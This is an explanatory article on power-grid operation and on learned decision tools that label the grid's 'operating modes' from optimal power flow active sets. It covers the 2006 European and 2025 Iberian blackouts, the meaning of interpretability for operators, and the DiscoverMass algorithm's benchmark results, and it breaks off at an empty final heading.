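# Interpretable operating modes and human oversight of learned decision tools in power-grid control

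## What grid operators decide and how a mistake can become a blackout

A transmission system operator (TSO) is the company that runs a high-voltage power grid, which carries electricity over long distances from power plants to towns and factories. Operators in its control room watch the grid day and night, decide what to change and order the change. Researchers, some of them at TSOs, now train software on past and simulated grid situations to recommend these decisions. Some of these learned tools first place the grid in one of a few operating modes, instead of outputting only a list of control values. Each mode is a distinct way of running the grid that covers many similar situations, such as "this corridor is full, so these plants cover the rest". The hope is that an operator can check a recommendation in this form, and reject a bad one, more easily than a column of numbers. People seldom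 measure whether this is true, though they often assert it. Judging the claim requires some knowledge of what operators do, how little time they sometimes have and what a wrong decision can cause.

### From the day ahead to real time

Operators start from a forecast. On the day before, a TSO estimates demand, generation and the flows that will result, and sets them against the list of lines that maintenance crews want out of service. Neighbouring TSOs need the same information, because their grids form one machine. In 2006, according to UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, each TSO in continental Europe prepared a forecast file at around 18:00 for the coming day, which the others could use to run checks on an area larger than their own. (UCTE was the association of those TSOs.)

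*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written by staff at the French transmission system operator RTE, describes how operators work on the day itself. They have forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours. When they see a problem coming, they think of a remedy, mainly from experience, enter it by hand in a simulation tool and look at the flows it would produce. If it fails, they try another.

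These measures, called remedial actions, relieve an overload or another violated limit. A topological action reroutes power by switching lines or reconnecting elements inside a substation. Redispatch changes the output of power plants, which usually costs money because a more expensive plant replaces a cheaper one. Operators can also draw on batteries or limit consumption by a few percent. Switching a line is quick, but starting a plant can take a few hours, so operators sometimes have to order redispatch before the overload occurs.

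Much of the routine work of running a grid is now automated. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) lists automatic control of generator output, automatic reclosing of lines after a fault and automated security checks. In most control centres, operators still carry out planned switching, study the grid before an outage and respond to unexpected failures. Their real-time work therefore increasingly consists of rare and awkward cases. Each upgrade of protection and control equipment also tends to send more alarms to the control room, and superfluous messages overwhelm the operators.

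Operators also can't test every possible grid layout in the simulator. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, counted the valid layouts for a small part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with seven controllable substations. Reconfiguring one substation gives about 200 layouts, reconfiguring two gives about 15,000, and reconfiguring three gives about 600,000. At one second per flow calculation, checking the three-substation layouts alone would take a week. Each choice also affects which actions remain available later, so the best layout now may be a poor one for the next hour.

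### Why operators cannot simply route the power

Power on an alternating-current grid spreads over all available paths at once rather than following a chosen route, and more of it takes the paths with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current). In a made-up example, three identical lines connect substations A, B and C in a triangle. A plant at A sends 90 megawatts (MW) to a town at C. The path through B has twice the impedance of the direct line, so two thirds of the power (60 MW) goes straight from A to C and one third (30 MW) goes through B.

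Now suppose that the line A–C can carry only 50 MW, while the other two can carry 100 MW each. Lines have limits because current heats them, and a protection device called a relay disconnects a line if its current exceeds a set value. The line A–C is 10 MW over its limit, and the other two have spare capacity, but the operator cannot directly move 10 MW from one path to the other and can only change the conditions that produce the flows.

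One way is redispatch. If a second plant stands at B, the operator can lower A's output to 60 MW and raise B's to 30 MW. Line A–C then carries two thirds of A's output and one third of B's, or 40 + 10 = 50 MW. Another way is a topological action, in which the operator opens line A–C. All 90 MW then flow through B, which is within the limits and costs nothing, but the town now depends on a single path.

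Real grids have a few devices that can steer power, such as phase-shifting transformers and direct-current links, but these help only where they are installed. Trade contracts do not determine the route power takes. UCTE notes that physical flows in a highly meshed network often differ significantly from the exchanges traders have scheduled.

Optimal power flow (OPF) is the calculation of the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within all limits. If power from A costs 20 euros per megawatt-hour and power from B costs 50, the calculation for the triangle is:

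minimise 20·g_A + 50·g_B

subject to g_A + g_B = 90 and (2/3)·g_A + (1/3)·g_B ≤ 50

where g_A and g_B are the outputs of the two plants. The answer is the redispatch above, 60 MW and 30 MW, for 2,700 euros an hour. Without the line limit A would supply everything for 1,800 euros. The solution also has a short description in words: the line A–C is full and B covers the rest.

This is the DC version of OPF. The name misleads, for it has nothing to do with direct-current lines. It refers to a simplification in which the flow on a line between substations i and j is

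P = (θ_i − θ_j) / x

Here θ is the phase angle at each substation, roughly the timing of its alternating voltage, and x is the line's reactance, the main part of its impedance. The equation is linear, so computers solve even large cases quickly. The AC version keeps the full equations. With line resistance left out, the flow becomes

P = V_i · V_j · sin(θ_i − θ_j) / x

where V is the voltage at each end, and a second set of equations covers reactive power, the part of the power that swings back and forth and holds the voltage up or down. The AC problem is nonlinear and much harder to solve. The DC version assumes that every voltage sits at its nominal value, so a plan that looks fine in it can still be impossible, or dangerous, on the real grid. In 2025 it was voltage that failed.

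### N-1 security and the cascade

A grid with no overloaded line can still be one fault away from an overload. TSOs therefore require N-1 security, which means the grid must stay within limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. The triangle's cheapest plan fails this test. If lightning takes out line B–C, all 90 MW must flow through A–C, which can carry only 50 MW. A plant at C that supplied 40 MW of the town's demand would prevent this overload, but the plan would cost more. Much of the cost of running a grid safely comes from protecting it against faults that mostly do not happen.

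A cascade follows when the margin is missing. A line carries more current than its relay allows, and the relay disconnects it. Its power shifts at once to the remaining paths. Another line then exceeds its own relay setting and trips, which shifts the flow onto even fewer lines. After enough steps, the grid breaks into separate islands. An island that was importing power has too little generation, and its frequency falls below the normal 50 hertz. Automatic devices then cut off customers to restore the balance (load shedding). Some generators disconnect automatically at low frequency, which worsens the shortage. N-1 security covers only the first loss, so operators must then find a new secure state before a second occurs.

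### The European grid split of 4 November 2006

The fullest account of one such evening comes from UCTE itself and gives the decisions minute by minute. The account is not independent, because UCTE's investigation committee drew on nearly all the member companies and relied on information from the TSOs without auditing them.

On 18 September 2006, the shipyard Meyerwerft asked E.ON Netz, a German TSO, to switch off the double-circuit 380 kV line Conneforde–Diele at 01:00 on 5 November, while the ship *Norwegian Pearl* travelled down the river Ems. Similar requests had caused no trouble in earlier years. E.ON Netz calculated that its grid would remain N-1 secure and informed its neighbours, RWE TSO and the Dutch TSO TenneT. Both ran their own checks and found their grids highly loaded but secure. The companies agreed to cut the cross-border capacity available to traders for those hours.

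On 3 November the shipyard asked to move the operation three hours earlier, to 22:00 on the 4th, and E.ON Netz provisionally agreed. UCTE's chronology mentions a new analysis at this point, but according to its chapter on causes, staff only estimated the flows from experience and did not calculate what a further outage would do. The forecast file that E.ON Netz sent out that evening omitted the disconnection. RWE TSO and TenneT learned of the new time at 19:00 on the 4th, when the auction rules no longer allowed anyone to reduce the traded exchanges.

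At 21:29 a flow calculation at E.ON Netz showed no limit violations. Staff assumed, again without calculating it, that the grid would also be N-1 secure once the line was open. They opened the line's two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. The flow on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line, which joins the grids of E.ON Netz and RWE TSO, jumped by more than 600 MW.

That line's relays were set to trip at 3,000 amperes (A) on the E.ON Netz side and 2,100 A on the RWE side. E.ON Netz had set its upper alarm at 2,000 A, only 100 A below the RWE setting. E.ON Netz later said that its operators did not know the RWE setting. RWE TSO said that it had supplied the value, most recently in September 2003, and according to UCTE, RWE TSO gave the value again by telephone that evening.

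Between 21:41 and 21:52 the control rooms spoke by phone several times and agreed that the situation was tight, but nobody declared an emergency. E.ON Netz could have ordered redispatch at plants such as Wilhelmshaven or Heyden, as it had several times in similar situations, but until 22:07 it saw no immediate need. Around 22:00 the flow began to climb, mostly because power exchanges routinely shift on the hour, and between 22:05 and 22:07 the current exceeded RWE's warning value of 1,795 A. At 22:08 RWE TSO called to ask for urgent action, but by then redispatch would have taken too long.

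The operators at E.ON Netz chose a topological action: coupling two separate busbars at the Landesbergen substation. A busbar is the heavy conductor to which the lines in a substation connect. Coupling two busbars joins two electrical nodes into one, which changes how much current flows on every line that meets there. The operators estimated, without calculating, that this would lower the current towards Wehrendorf by about 80 A. In the rush, they did not consult RWE TSO. They closed the coupling at 22:10:11. The investigators' simulations later showed that this raised the current by 67 A. At 22:10:13 the relay at Wehrendorf disconnected the line.

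A 220 kV line tripped next, then lines inside the E.ON Netz grid, then others in Austria, Croatia and Hungary. By 22:10:28 lines were tripping across the middle of Germany and the continental grid was breaking into three parts. The western part, from Portugal to Croatia, lost 8,940 MW of imports, and within eight seconds its frequency fell to about 49 hertz. Load shedding cut off some 17,000 MW of consumption, nearly twice the lost imports, because about 10,900 MW of generation tripped as well. Much of that generation was small wind and heat-and-power units outside the TSOs' control. More than 15 million households lost power. The north-eastern part had a surplus of power, which drove its frequency up to about 51.4 hertz. The TSOs reconnected the three parts after 38 minutes and restored normal conditions everywhere in less than two hours.

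UCTE named the missing N-1 security and poor co-ordination between TSOs as the two main causes. It concluded that the rushed decision to couple the busbars "cannot be considered as a cause", because the grid was already insecure. In its simulations, the loss of either of two other lines from 21:40 on would have pushed the current on Landesbergen–Wehrendorf above 2,100 A. However, neither of those lines had failed, and the coupling was the final change that tripped Landesbergen–Wehrendorf. It is unclear whether the line would have held without the coupling, since the flow had already been rising for about eight minutes.

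Unlike most of its peers, E.ON Netz also had no automatic tool to recompute N-1 security at regular intervals. UCTE recommended making such calculations mandatory, connecting them to the alarm system, and testing remedial actions in advance by numerical simulation.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of continental Spain and Portugal lost power. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the investigation was carried out under ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, by a panel of 49 experts from TSOs, regional co-ordination centres and regulators, led by two experts from unaffected TSOs. In this cascade, generators disconnected because the voltage was too high. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so it rose further.

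Earlier that day, operators had dealt with a different problem, oscillations, which are slow swings of power and frequency between distant parts of the European grid. The Spanish and French TSOs had an agreed protocol against them. One of its main measures, according to the Spanish TSO Red Eléctrica (2025), is to switch the direct-current link between Santa Llogaia and Baixas to fixed power, which keeps its flow constant. In its other setting, AC emulation, the link imitates an ordinary line, so its flow follows the phase angles at its two ends and swings with them. These settings are control modes of one device, not operating modes of the grid. According to an ENTSO-E statement quoted by S&P Global, operators switched the link to fixed power that day, used trades to reduce the flow between France and Spain, and coupled internal lines in southern Spain.

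The measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines push the voltage up, and damping the oscillations had left the lines less loaded. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the briefing on the panel's findings, counts this rise among the factors behind the blackout. The briefing attributes the rise to the agreed measures as a package, so there is no basis for blaming the link's change of mode alone.

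Operators could lower high voltage by connecting shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. But they had had to disconnect reactors when the oscillations caused low voltage, and reconnecting one in Spain is a manual operation. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service, and there was no time to connect the rest. In the province of Granada, 355 MW of generation tripped at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW tripped in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces one second later. By 12:33:21 all alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Load shedding started as designed but could not help, because cutting off customers corrects a shortage of power and does not lower high voltage.

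ENTSO-E finds no single root cause. Many renewable plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, some conventional plants provided less voltage support than the rules required, and the Spanish grid allowed voltages up to 435 kV, close to the level at which generators disconnect. Operators could not have changed these conditions at noon on the day of the blackout.

### How much time there was to decide

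In both cases the last phase was too fast for operators to intervene. In 2006 the grid began to split 17 seconds after the busbar coupling, and in Spain the lines to France were lost 24 seconds after the first large trip. Operators have to act earlier, but their options shrink as the trouble becomes visible. At 21:45 E.ON Netz could still have ordered redispatch, whose effect it knew from practice. At 22:08 only switching was fast enough, and in a meshed grid it is hard to predict even whether switching will raise or lower the current. German rules also favored switching, because operators had to exhaust topological actions, which cost nothing, before they paid for redispatch.

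The staff had time to run a flow calculation but did not think one necessary. Viebahn and colleagues estimate that one calculation takes about a second, and even if the systems of 2006 needed far longer, they had half an hour to prepare and test a remedy. A better tool would not obviously have prevented the error, and one that used E.ON Netz's own relay setting would have shown the line as safe up to 3,000 A. The Iberian operators, by contrast, followed a tested protocol that worked as intended but reduced the margin against a different kind of danger. An operator judging a recommendation in such a moment needs to know what the action will do to the overloaded line and what else it will change.

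## What an operating mode is and in what sense it can be understood

The argument for showing operators a mode instead of a column of generator outputs appears in a paper mainly about computing speed. In *Learning for Constrained Optimization* (2019, first circulated in 2018), Misra, Roald and Ng looked for a faster way to do a calculation that grid companies repeat all day with slightly different inputs. They proposed that software learn which limits the best solution reaches, called the active set, and work out the generator outputs from those limits.

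They gave four reasons, three of them computational. The active set holds just enough information to recover the best solution, choosing from a finite list is easier to learn than predicting many continuous numbers, and engineered systems seem to use only a few active sets. The fourth reason is that "active sets often correspond to meaningful operational patterns", so a model built on them can help humans decide. They called this point critical for power grids, where experienced operators frequently make the final decision and a bad one can cause a blackout.

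They offered this as an argument for the method but did not test it. They ran experiments on 15 benchmark grids with 3 to 1,951 buses (the nodes where lines, plants and loads connect). They counted the active sets and the samples needed to find them, and measured how often the known sets produced the best solution in 20,000 new cases. No operator took part, and the paper gives no example of a mode in an operator's words. *Statistical Learning for DC Optimal Power Flow* (Ng, Misra and colleagues, 2018) had applied the same idea to the same kind of benchmark, also only in simulation.

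### Two modes on a grid with two plants

Optimal power flow (OPF) fits a general form:

minimise f(x, ω) subject to g_j(x, ω) ≤ 0 for every limit j

Here x stands for what the operator can set, such as plant outputs, and ω for what the operator cannot, such as demand and wind. At the best solution x*, most limits have room to spare. The active set is the list of those that have none:

A*(ω) = { j : g_j(x*, ω) = 0 }

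An operating mode of this type is the pattern shared by all situations with the same active set. A small made-up grid has two of them. Plant A produces power at 20 euros per megawatt-hour, up to 200 MW, and sends it to a town over a line that can carry 100 MW. Plant B stands in the town and produces up to 60 MW at 50 euros. If the town's demand is d, the calculation is:

minimise 20·g_A + 50·g_B

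subject to g_A + g_B = d, 0 ≤ g_A ≤ 200, 0 ≤ g_B ≤ 60 and g_A ≤ 100

At a demand of 80 MW, A supplies everything for 1,600 euros an hour, and the only limit reached is B's minimum of zero. At 130 MW, A supplies 100 MW and B supplies 30 MW for 3,500 euros an hour, and the only limit reached is the line's capacity.

| | Demand up to 100 MW | Demand from 100 to 160 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Limit reached | B at zero | Line full |
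| In an operator's words | "A carries the town and B is off" | "The line is full, so B covers the rest" |
| Outputs | g_A = d, g_B = 0 | g_A = 100, g_B = d − 100 |
| Next megawatt | From A, at 20 euros | From B, at 50 euros |

Once operators know the mode and the demand, they no longer need an optimisation, because the balance of supply and demand and the limit that the solution reaches give two equations for the two unknown outputs. When demand exceeds 160 MW, no solution exists because the line and plant B are both at their limits. The grid has five limits, but the other three do not define modes. For instance, running A at 200 MW would overload the line, and running B at full output while the line had spare capacity would waste money. The number of conceivable active sets grows exponentially with the size of a grid, but only a few occur on most benchmarks.

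Ng and colleagues show how to read a mode on a grid with n plants. The balance equation and n − 1 limits provide the n equations needed for the solution. Each plant is at its maximum, is at its minimum, or has an output that follows a linear rule as demand or wind changes. In the line-full mode, plant A is in the third group even though its output is constant, because the line holds it at 100 MW, below its own maximum of 200 MW.

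That is a sensible way to describe a dispatch, but the list gets long. Their largest test grid has 366 generators, so each of its active sets contains 365 limits, too many for anyone to read in a control room. A phrase like "the line is full" covers only part of the list, and neither paper explains how to choose that part. One option would be to describe only the change from the current mode, since neighbouring modes usually differ by a single limit. In the two-plant grid, the only change is that "line full" replaces "B at zero".

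N-1 security makes the wording harder still. Suppose the line to the town has two circuits, each able to carry 100 MW. The operator must still limit the total to 100 MW, because if one circuit fails, the other has to carry all of it. The numbers in the table therefore stay the same. But at a demand of 130 MW, the operator's screen shows each circuit carrying only 50 MW, while the tool reports that the line is full. The correct label is "the line would be full if one circuit failed". This problem did not arise in Misra and colleagues' experiments because the OPF they tested includes only the limits of the intact grid.

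### Binding limits, running plants and substation layouts

Active sets are one kind of mode, and the pattern of which plants are running is another. Many plants cannot run below a minimum output, so switching one on is a yes-or-no decision. If plant B must produce at least 20 MW whenever it runs, then at a demand of 105 MW it produces 20 MW and A produces 85 MW. The line now has 15 MW to spare although B is on, so neither description in the table fits. Two plants allow four on/off patterns, and each further plant doubles the number.

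The layout of the substations gives a third kind of operating mode. Each layout opens different paths to the power, so it has its own flow equations and its own collection of active sets. A complete description of how a grid is running would combine all three kinds, as in "the busbars at this substation are coupled, plants 1 and 3 are running, and the northern corridor is full".

For an operator, these kinds of mode differ in what it takes to change them. The binding limits can change on their own as demand rises, and the operator responds by adjusting plants that are already running. Switching is quicker than starting a plant, which is slow, but its effects are the hardest to predict, as the busbar coupling of 2006 showed. Misra and colleagues designed their method for a general class of problems that can include yes-or-no decisions, but they tested it only on the DC version of OPF, where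 the layout is fixed and every output is continuous. Evidence that binding-limit modes are few or easy to read therefore doesn't apply to substation layouts.

### The system states operators already use

Control rooms already have a few terms for the condition of the grid. In *The Adaptive Reliability Control System* (1967), Dy Liacco, an engineer at the Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company, divided grid operation into three "modes of operation or operating states", each with its own objective. In the preventive state, which others called normal, the aim is to keep supplying all customers at minimum cost. In the emergency state, the aim is to relieve the strain on the grid and keep as many customers supplied as possible, with cost secondary. In the restorative state, after some customers have lost power, the aim is to reconnect all of them safely in the shortest time.

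The European Union's guideline on transmission system operation now defines five states: normal, alert, emergency, blackout and restoration. In the alert state, a grid is still within its limits for voltage and power flow, but at least one fault on the transmission system operator's (TSO's) list would violate a limit even after remedial actions, or reserves or frequency fall short by set amounts. The emergency state applies when the grid violates a limit or when certain control-room tools have been out of action for more than 30 minutes. The blackout state applies when a TSO's area has lost more than half its demand, or all voltage for at least three minutes. Each TSO must determine its grid's state in real time and run a contingency analysis, which calculates what each listed fault would do, at least every 15 minutes. By these definitions, the E.ON Netz grid was probably in the alert state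 from the time staff opened the Conneforde–Diele line in 2006.

The state of a grid measures how much danger it is in, while its operating mode describes what limits it and which plant serves the next megawatt. Either can change without the other. When the two-plant grid has two circuits to the town, losing one of them is harmless in both modes, so the mode can change while the state, as far as line faults go, stays normal. If one circuit fails at a demand of 80 MW, the mode is still "A carries the town and B is off", but the grid is now in the alert state because losing the remaining circuit would leave at most 60 MW from B to meet that demand.

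Dy Liacco devised his states because a single control scheme for everything would have been too complex, not to make anything readable. Much of his plan was to automate decisions that he thought people could no longer make fast enough. The active set also began as a computational convenience, and perhaps it will enter the operators' language as the states did. But there are only a handful of states, each with written thresholds and the same meaning on every grid, whereas an active set belongs to one grid and its meaning can change when the TSO builds a line.

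### Three meanings of "interpretable"

People who call a mode-based tool interpretable may mean that the operator recognises the mode's label, can read the rule the tool used to choose the mode, or can check what follows from the mode. A tool can have any of these properties without the others.

A recognisable label can still mislead. In the triangle of three lines used earlier to explain redispatch, the cheapest plan also had a full line, with plant B covering the rest. The words are nearly the same as in the two-plant grid. There, B serves each extra megawatt alone. In the triangle, a third of B's power also flows over the full line A–C, so the two equations

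g_A + g_B = d and (2/3)·g_A + (1/3)·g_B = 50

give g_A = 150 − d and g_B = 2d − 150. For each extra megawatt of demand, B has to rise by 2 MW and A has to fall by 1 MW. This costs 2 × 50 − 20 = 80 euros, more than either plant charges. An operator who took "B covers the rest" at face value and raised B by 1 MW would overload the line.

Choosing the mode is simple in the two-plant grid because the line is full whenever demand exceeds 100 MW. On a real grid, the choice depends on demand, wind and outages at hundreds of places. A neural network can make that choice, but the operator may then see a familiar label without a readable reason for it. Misra and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by computing a solution for every active set they had found and keeping one that broke no limit. They left classifiers, which predict the mode directly, for later work.

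An operator can check a mode's consequences without knowing how the tool chose it, because the mode implies definite outputs and flows that can be tested in a simulator. For example, "A carries the town" at a demand of 130 MW would put 130 MW on a 100 MW line. Of the three properties, checkable consequences would have helped most at Landesbergen in 2006. The operators there fully understood "couple the busbars" and had chosen it for a reason they could state, but they did not know what it would do to the current.

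The phrase "meaningful operational patterns" refers mainly to labels, so Misra and colleagues' claim is weakest where an operator most needs help. User surveys don't separate the three meanings well either. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) adapts a standard trust questionnaire for a tool that recommends remedies to grid operators. The questionnaire usefully scores "understandable" apart from "reliable" and "technical competence", but its definition of "understandable" covers both knowing how the system works and being able to predict its performance, and users might be able to do one but not the other. The answers also record what users believe about their own understanding, on a scale from 1 to 5.

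### How experts recognise a situation

The better argument for labels comes from psychology. In the 1980s, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed fire crew commanders about difficult, non-routine incidents for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a report for the US Army. According to an account of the research published by the USDA Forest Service, the commanders had about 20 years of experience and made around 80% of their decisions in less than a minute. They told the researchers that they never made decisions and simply followed procedures.

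Klein and colleagues examined 156 decision points and found signs that the commander had compared two or more options side by side in fewer than 12% of them. In more than 80%, the commander had recognised the situation as a familiar type and immediately thought of the action that goes with it. The researchers called this recognition-primed decision making. The commander still considers whether that one option will work before acting on it. The figures come from interviews after the event, so they depend on memory, and they don't measure how often the commanders were right.

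Greitzer and Podmore (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, applied this model to grid operators. An operator picks up cues from displays and alarms and matches them to a pattern, such as "the voltages in an area are very weak" or "the system is vulnerable to the loss of a single line". The operator then recalls one or more actions that go with the pattern, such as rescheduling generators or switching a line, and mentally simulates the action using simple models of how the grid behaves. One of their examples is that lowering generation at the sending end of a line and raising it at the receiving end relieves the line, which is the move into the line-full mode of the two-plant grid. The model also fits the routine that Marot and colleagues described at the French TSO.

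If operators do work like this, a tool that names a familiar pattern helps them assess the situation faster than a column of numbers would, but the evidence for this is thin. Greitzer and Podmore used a single training scenario scripted by industry experts, so their study shows how experts think operators reason. Their patterns also mostly describe problems, such as weak voltage or a possible cascade. An active set instead describes the cheapest solution, which operators may not recognise as readily.

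### When a familiar pattern misleads

Klein later examined the limits of such intuition with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose field, the study of biases, had stressed its failures. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. Grid operators meet these conditions only in part. The physics is regular, and operators see the result of a switching action on the screen almost at once. But serious emergencies are rare, so operators get little practice at the decisions that matter most, and the grid changes as new lines and wind farms connect.

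A situation can also resemble a known one but differ in a way that is not apparent. To the staff of E.ON Netz, the line disconnection of 2006 looked like those of earlier years. In *A Sensemaking Perspective on Situation Awareness in Power Grid Operations*, Greitzer, Schur and colleagues (2008) recommend asking why what the operators saw made sense to them at the time of such an error. The 2006 disconnection seemed familiar because the request was routine and the relay setting that made it different belonged to a neighbouring company.

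When no stored pattern fits, operators have to fall back on slower analysis, which may take time they do not have. Bose, Podmore and Spanel (2023) point out that blackouts used to come mainly from instability, uncontrolled separation and cascading outages, but now also follow firestorms, hurricanes and cyberattacks. Greitzer and Podmore add that experienced operators can usually estimate the direction in which a control action will push the grid, but that the size of the effect is very difficult to judge in unusual conditions. This may overstate how well operators can predict the direction when switching, since those at Landesbergen got it wrong.

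The cue may also be false. In Greitzer and Podmore's scenario, operators trying to reconnect parts of a grid after a blackout ask a neighbouring power station for more reactive power, expecting this to raise the voltage on their side. Neither the voltage nor the flow on the connecting line changes, although their displays show the line's breakers as closed. Someone inspects the breakers and finds one open, with a faulty switch reporting it as closed.

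A tool that assigns the wrong mode gives operators the same kind of false cue, and a familiar mode name may make the cue more convincing. The operators in the scenario noticed the error because they knew what voltage and flow to expect from a closed breaker and saw that the readings did not match. To catch a wrong mode the same way, an operator would need to see the flows that mode implies next to the actual flows on the grid.

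## Finding the modes a grid uses

A tool can only name a mode that is already on its list, so its builder first has to find out which modes the grid uses. Nobody can write down every conceivable active set except on a tiny grid. A grid with n plants and m lines has 2(n + m) limits, because each plant has a minimum and a maximum and each line has a limit in each direction. Ng and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of active sets:

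b ≤ C(2(n + m), n)

This is the number of ways to choose n limits out of 2(n + m). It is 26,334 for a 5-bus benchmark with 5 plants and 6 lines, and has more than 100 digits for the 300-bus benchmark, with 69 plants and 411 lines. Yet 5,000 simulated situations with slightly different demands produced one active set on the 5-bus grid and 37 on the 300-bus grid.

Many combinations are impossible, since a plant cannot be at its minimum and its maximum at once, and many others waste money. Most of the rest never come up because most limits are either always reached or never reached. Deka and Misra (2019), in *Learning for DC-OPF*, solved 50,000 situations on the 300-bus grid and found that this was true of 97.3% of the generator limits and 99.2% of the line limits. Only about 17 limits ever changed status. Seventeen limits that switched independently would allow 131,072 combinations, but Deka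 and Misra observed only 78, partly because limits tend to change together.

### How DiscoverMass builds the list

The difficulty is knowing when to stop looking. Coverage is the probability that a new situation belongs to a mode already on the list, and nobody can calculate it directly, because the missing modes are unknown. Misra and colleagues estimate it from how often unlisted modes keep turning up. They define the mass of a mode as the probability that it is the best one in a new situation:

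π(A) = P(A = A*(ω))

The coverage of a list is the sum of the masses of its modes. Their algorithm, DiscoverMass, works as follows:

1. Draw M situations at random from an assumed distribution of demand, starting with M = 1. Solve the OPF for each and record its active set.
2. Draw a further W situations, called the window, and solve those too. The rate of discovery R is the fraction of them whose active set did not occur among the first M.
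3. Stop if R is below α − ε. Otherwise raise M by one, so that the first situation in the window joins the earlier ones, top up the window and check again.

Here α is the largest undiscovered mass the user will accept, and ε is a margin in case R is too low by chance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the list's coverage is at least 1 − α when the algorithm stops. This guarantee holds for any distribution of demand and any kind of limit, provided that the situations are drawn independently from the distribution the tool will later be used on.

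The guarantee depends on a large enough window:

W = (2γ / ε²) · max(ln M₀, ln M), with M₀ = 1 + (γ / (δ(γ − 1)))^(1/(γ − 1))

The tuning parameter γ trades a short first window against faster growth later. Misra and colleagues chose α = 0.05, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.04 and γ = 2, which gives:

M₀ = 1 + 2 / 0.01 = 201

W = (4 / 0.0016) · ln 201 = 2,500 × 5.303, or 13,259 after rounding up

α − ε = 0.01

So the algorithm stops when fewer than 1% of the 13,259 situations in the window, at most 132, show an unlisted mode. The window is this long because the algorithm checks repeatedly, and each check is another chance to stop too early by luck. At any one check, the probability that the undiscovered mass exceeds R by more than ε is below e^(−Wε²/2), or about 1 in 40,000. Once M passes 201, the window grows fast enough that the risks over all checks add up to at most 1 in 100, but slowly enough to remain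 practical.

The guarantee can hold even when the algorithm misses the mode in which the operator has something to decide. In the two-plant grid, the line is full once demand exceeds 100 MW. If demand averages 95 MW with a standard deviation of 3%, the line is full in about 4% of situations, which is too often for the algorithm to stop with only "A carries the town" on its list. If demand averages 92 MW with the same 3% standard deviation, the line is full in only about 0.2% of situations. About 25 of these would appear in the first window, and the algorithm would stop at once with one mode and 99.8% coverage. As written, the algorithm also keeps any modes it finds in the window, but Misra and colleagues' published counts leave these out.

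### Results on 15 benchmark grids

Misra and colleagues ran DiscoverMass on their 15 benchmark grids with the DC version of OPF. They varied each load independently, using either a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3% of the load or a uniform distribution within 9% of the load. They stopped any run that reached M = 22,000.

Ng and colleagues tested how well a short, fixed list of modes would work. They ranked the modes on each grid by frequency and kept the ten most common. In each of 5,000 new situations, they tried all ten and took the cheapest plan that broke no limit. The table shows both sets of results for seven of the grids.

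| Grid | Modes found, normal variation | Modes found, uniform variation | Situations solved optimally with ten modes (normal variation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118-bus | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 1,888-bus (French) | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 1,951-bus (French) | 5 | 11 | 100% |
| 73-bus | 19 | 130 (unfinished) | 98.1% |
| 300-bus | 24 | 293 | 97.2% |
| 200-bus | 174 | 236 | 47.6% |
| 240-bus | 2,993 (unfinished) | 2,993 (unfinished) | 35.5% |

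On 11 of the 15 grids, the algorithm found at most 10 modes under normal variation and at most 17 under uniform variation. On the larger French grid, it needed 47 situations before the window to find five modes, and these gave the best solution in 99.4% of 20,000 new situations. Four of the smallest grids had a single mode, so a mode label there would give an operator no information.

The clear failure was on the 240-bus grid, where about 8% of new situations still belonged to an unlisted mode after 22,000 situations and 2,993 modes. (Misra and colleagues print the same figures for both kinds of variation, including the rate of discovery, so one entry may be a copying error. Ng and colleagues counted 1,114 modes after 5,000 situations, which makes the entry for normal variation plausible.) A hundred modes solved only 66.3% of situations optimally on this grid, but solved all of them on the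 300-bus grid.

Grids also differ in what happens when the right mode is missing. On the 200-bus grid, the ten modes gave the cheapest plan less than half the time, but one of them always gave a plan within the limits, so the missing modes only raised costs. On the 240-bus grid, the ten modes gave no workable plan in 64.5% of situations. On most of the other grids, as on the 240-bus grid, the short list gave either the best plan or none.

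The number of modes found also depends on how many situations are sampled. On the 300-bus grid with normal variation of 3%, Misra and colleagues counted 24 modes in 1,257 situations, Ng and colleagues counted 37 in 5,000, and Deka and Misra counted 78 in 50,000. The modes that appear only in larger samples are so rare that ten modes still cover 97% of situations. A count of a grid's modes means little unless it comes with the share of situations those modes cover and a description of the situations sampled.

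### What makes a grid complicated

Size does not explain the difference, since the two largest grids are among the simplest. Misra and colleagues suspect that the 200-bus and 240-bus models behave oddly because engineers made them by condensing larger grids. They also point out that the 73-bus grid has unusually many plants (99) and consists of three identical areas. These explanations are plausible but after the fact, and the researchers did not test them by, for example, condensing one of the French grids and counting again.

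Identical plants also inflate the count. If two plants at the same substation charge the same price, several solutions cost the same, and each has its own active set. The solver then needs a consistent rule for choosing one. Deka and Misra attribute some of their classifier's difficulty on the 73-bus grid to such ties. An operator would see no difference between modes that differ only in which of two identical plants produces more power.

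The better-supported explanation is how much demand varies. Ng and colleagues repeated their count on the 300-bus grid with standard deviations from 1% to 5%. Up to 3%, the number of modes soon levelled off. At 4% and 5% it was still growing after 10,000 situations, and the list no longer met their test for sufficient coverage. Switching from normal to uniform variation, which makes large deviations more common, had a similar effect, raising the count on this grid from 24 to 293. The same grid can therefore appear to have few modes or many, depending on how the experimenter chooses to vary demand.

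### What an uncovered 5 per cent contains

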